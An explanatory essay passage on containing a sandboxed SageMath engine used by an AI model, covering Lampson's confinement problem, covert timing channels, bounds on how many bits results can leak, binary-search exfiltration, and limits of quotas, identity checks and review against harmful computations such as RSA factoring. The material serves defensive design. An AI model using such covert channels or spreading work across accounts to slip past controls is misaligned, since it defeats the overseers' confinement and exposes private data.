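Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. In the curve fit, the analyst is the customer, and the stranger who wrote the header comment has a role like the owner's. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that gives wrong answers.

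Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage**, such as a temporary file that the program writes and its owner reads.
- **Legitimate channels**, which have to exist for another reason. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, since the amount charged could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody intended to carry information. A program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, for example, and another program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in speed.

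A covert channel may be very slow, but Lampson noted that suitable encoding can make even a faint signal reliable. There may also be no bug to fix. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, from the research institute SRI, explains that such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

Lampson proposed rules that would confine a program completely. The program must keep nothing between calls, and any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The customer must also fix everything the program could vary in the legitimate and covert channels, including the bill, so that the program has no way to send a message.

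This argument is informal and depends on knowing every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcing the rules can also hurt performance, because the computer may have to slow the program down or create pointless disk activity to hide what the program is doing.

A fresh container with no network meets several of these requirements. SageMath running in one keeps nothing between calls and has no shared storage or outside connection. But it can still leak information through a legitimate channel, the text it returns, or a covert one, such as its running time.

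Suppose the harness reports running times to the nearest tenth of a second, up to ten seconds. A program can then choose among about 100 finishing times, which conveys log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per call. The harness could close this channel by returning every result after exactly ten seconds, but 200 calls would then take more than half an hour.

Lampson's easier alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how much information each channel can carry. This is the main response to the confinement problem, and it works even if nobody understands the program.

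### A limit on what results can reveal

Leaving timing aside, a simple calculation gives the most that SageMath's results can reveal. If each result contains at most *b* bits, a call has at most 2ᵇ possible results. A series of *n* calls therefore has at most

(2ᵇ)ⁿ = 2ⁿᵇ

possible sequences of results. Someone who sees only the results can distinguish at most 2ⁿᵇ possible secrets, which means learning at most *nb* bits. This is true for any programs, even if the model uses each result to decide what to run next.

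The analyst could limit each result to 4,096 bytes, which is enough for a short table or an error message, or allow only yes-or-no answers. The difference is enormous:

| | Results of 4,096 bytes | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one call can reveal | 32,768 bits | 1 bit |
| Most that 200 calls can reveal | 6,553,600 bits | 200 bits |
| Finding the curve's two parameters to within about 0.00001 | 1 call | About 40 calls |
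| Learning whether each of 10,000 points is above the curve | 1 call | 10,000 calls |
| Finding out why a program failed | Usually 1 call | Many guesses |

The 40 calls come from repeated halving. If a parameter is known to be between 0 and 10, the first call can test whether it is above 5, the second whether it is above 2.5 or 7.5, depending on the first result, and so on. Twenty calls reduce the range to about 0.00001, and the second parameter needs another twenty.

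Losing error messages would probably bother the analyst more. If a program fails because it misspells a column name, the model learns only that it didn't get a "yes". It may need dozens of calls to find a mistake that a one-line error message would have identified.

Some mathematical questions need only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a set of constraints has a solution. The harness could restrict those calls to one bit with little loss and allow longer results only for work that needs them.

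The calculation depends on counting every possible reply. If the model can tell an error from a "no", each call has three possible results instead of two, so 200 calls can reveal about 317 bits. The harness can prevent this by reporting errors as "no", but that makes debugging even harder. The limit on calls also has to last as long as the secret does. If the count restarts with every conversation, an attacker can collect another 200 bits each time.

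Even 200 bits may be too many. A common type of SSH key contains a 256-bit secret. If an attacker learns 200 of them, only 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possibilities remain, and a well-equipped attacker could try them all. A short password would fit entirely within 200 bits. The limit works better for large secrets, such as a folder of unpublished measurements, than for small ones. To protect a key, the analyst should keep it out of the container.

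### When the answer itself is harmful

A computation can be dangerous even if it reads nothing private and changes nothing on the machine. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A public RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key and use it to read messages or forge signatures.

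On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public factoring challenge. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) counts it as the second factoring record in 16 days. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs (processors that do many calculations at once), and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

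The result doesn't endanger anyone directly, since RSA-896 was only a challenge number. The 2048-bit keys in common use are far harder to factor. But Weis considers old 1024-bit keys vulnerable to the many organisations with large numbers of GPUs.

Suppose someone asks for the factors of a real 1024-bit key. The number is public, so the program doesn't need a private file, and the calculation doesn't need a network connection. The answer passes an independent check because the factors multiply to the right number, and the log would record a correct call to an approved engine. None of these controls would show whether the request came from a company testing its own old equipment or from someone who plans to forge that company's signatures.

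Limiting the size of results hardly helps either. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both 135-digit factors of the number. One factor takes up 56 bytes, and dividing the number by it gives the other. A 4,096-byte result could hold 73 such factors. Even if each call returned only yes or no, 448 calls could return one factor bit by bit once the engine had found it.

#### Compute quotas

A limit on computing power is effective against a calculation as large as factoring RSA-896, which would take thirty GPU-years, or about 263,000 hours on one GPU. If each user may make 200 ten-minute calls on one GPU, each gets about 33 hours, so the factorization would use the full allowances of almost 7,900 users.

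An attacker could split the work of factoring a large number across many accounts. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that a record factorization took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. About 2,450 of those core-years went on *sieving*, a stage that many machines can carry out separately. A quota therefore has to apply jointly to everyone who may be working together, but a provider can't always identify them.

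Quotas also become outdated as methods improve. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the resources needed to forge 1024-bit signatures and found a less resource-intensive way to factor keys of that size. A quota that was too small to be dangerous before these results may now be less reassuring.

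Some harmful calculations need very little computing. If two badly designed devices generate RSA keys that share a prime, a laptop can find that prime in a fraction of a second by computing the greatest common divisor of the two public moduli. Any quota strict enough to stop this would also stop ordinary arithmetic.

#### Rules about users

A provider could reserve large factoring jobs for people who identify themselves and explain what they need. It could also ask for evidence that the number comes from a public challenge or from the user's own equipment. These checks would let the provider refuse suspicious requests and give investigators a name if someone misused the result.

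A provider asked to factor a number can't tell from the number alone who owns it. The provider could catch careless attackers by comparing requests with lists of known public keys. This would be less useful against someone who hides the number inside a larger program, because recognising a disguised factoring problem requires working out what the program computes. Stolen accounts would also be a problem.

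Refusal by one provider also matters less when people can do the work elsewhere. RSA-250 was factored with CADO-NFS, which is open-source software that anyone with enough hardware can run without the provider's permission.

#### Reviewing results

The provider could have an expert review important results before releasing them, which is reasonable for rare discoveries. When Anthropic announced a new cryptography result in November 2026, outside cryptographers judged it real but theoretical (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). One of them, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, said it wouldn't threaten today's encryption. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes a panel of 21 cryptographers, called CIRG, that now assesses claimed breaks and tries to calm false alarms.

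Experts can judge how serious a new method is and give people time to replace weak keys before the details come out, but they can't review hundreds of curve fits a day. A reviewer can confirm that a 135-digit factor is correct but can't tell from the digits what the user intends to do with it. Review also requires control of the engine, because a user who runs SageMath on their own computer sees the answer before any reviewer does.

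### Does a general-purpose engine defeat the controls?

The pessimistic view is that access control and sandboxing cannot fully contain a general-purpose engine. Permission to run SageMath is permission to run any program, and by Rice's theorem no checker can always separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Monitoring a program's effects instead requires the kernel and the proxy to work perfectly. It also leaves a semantic gap, because an effect doesn't show who requested it. Finally, an engine must return results to be useful, so there is always a channel out of the sandbox.

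The opposing view is that the controls still work if they restrict what the program can affect instead of what it contains. A program can't read a file that isn't in its container, even though Rice's theorem shows that its behavior can't in general be decided from its code. The limit of *nb* bits also holds for programs that nobody has examined. Controlling effects can also give the mathematician more freedom, since the container runs the original curve fit that the syntax filter refused.

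The second view is more convincing for the curve fit because the fit only needs to read one file and return two numbers. The analyst can block nearly everything else without understanding the program. This only requires a kernel that is much harder to get past than a filter inside Python.

The case for controlling a program's effects instead of judging the program is less convincing when a task needs effects that could do damage. If the model has to email a colleague or delete old results, someone must decide whether that particular email or deletion is right, though this is easier than judging the program.

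A sandbox does little to prevent a general-purpose engine from producing harmful answers. Factoring a stranger's RSA key has the same effects inside the sandbox as factoring a number set as a challenge, so the remaining controls have to limit who may use the engine and how much computing power they get. A narrower tool avoids the problem where one is available. For example, an analyst who needs only curve fits can give the model only `fit_curve`, which is no use for factoring RSA keys.
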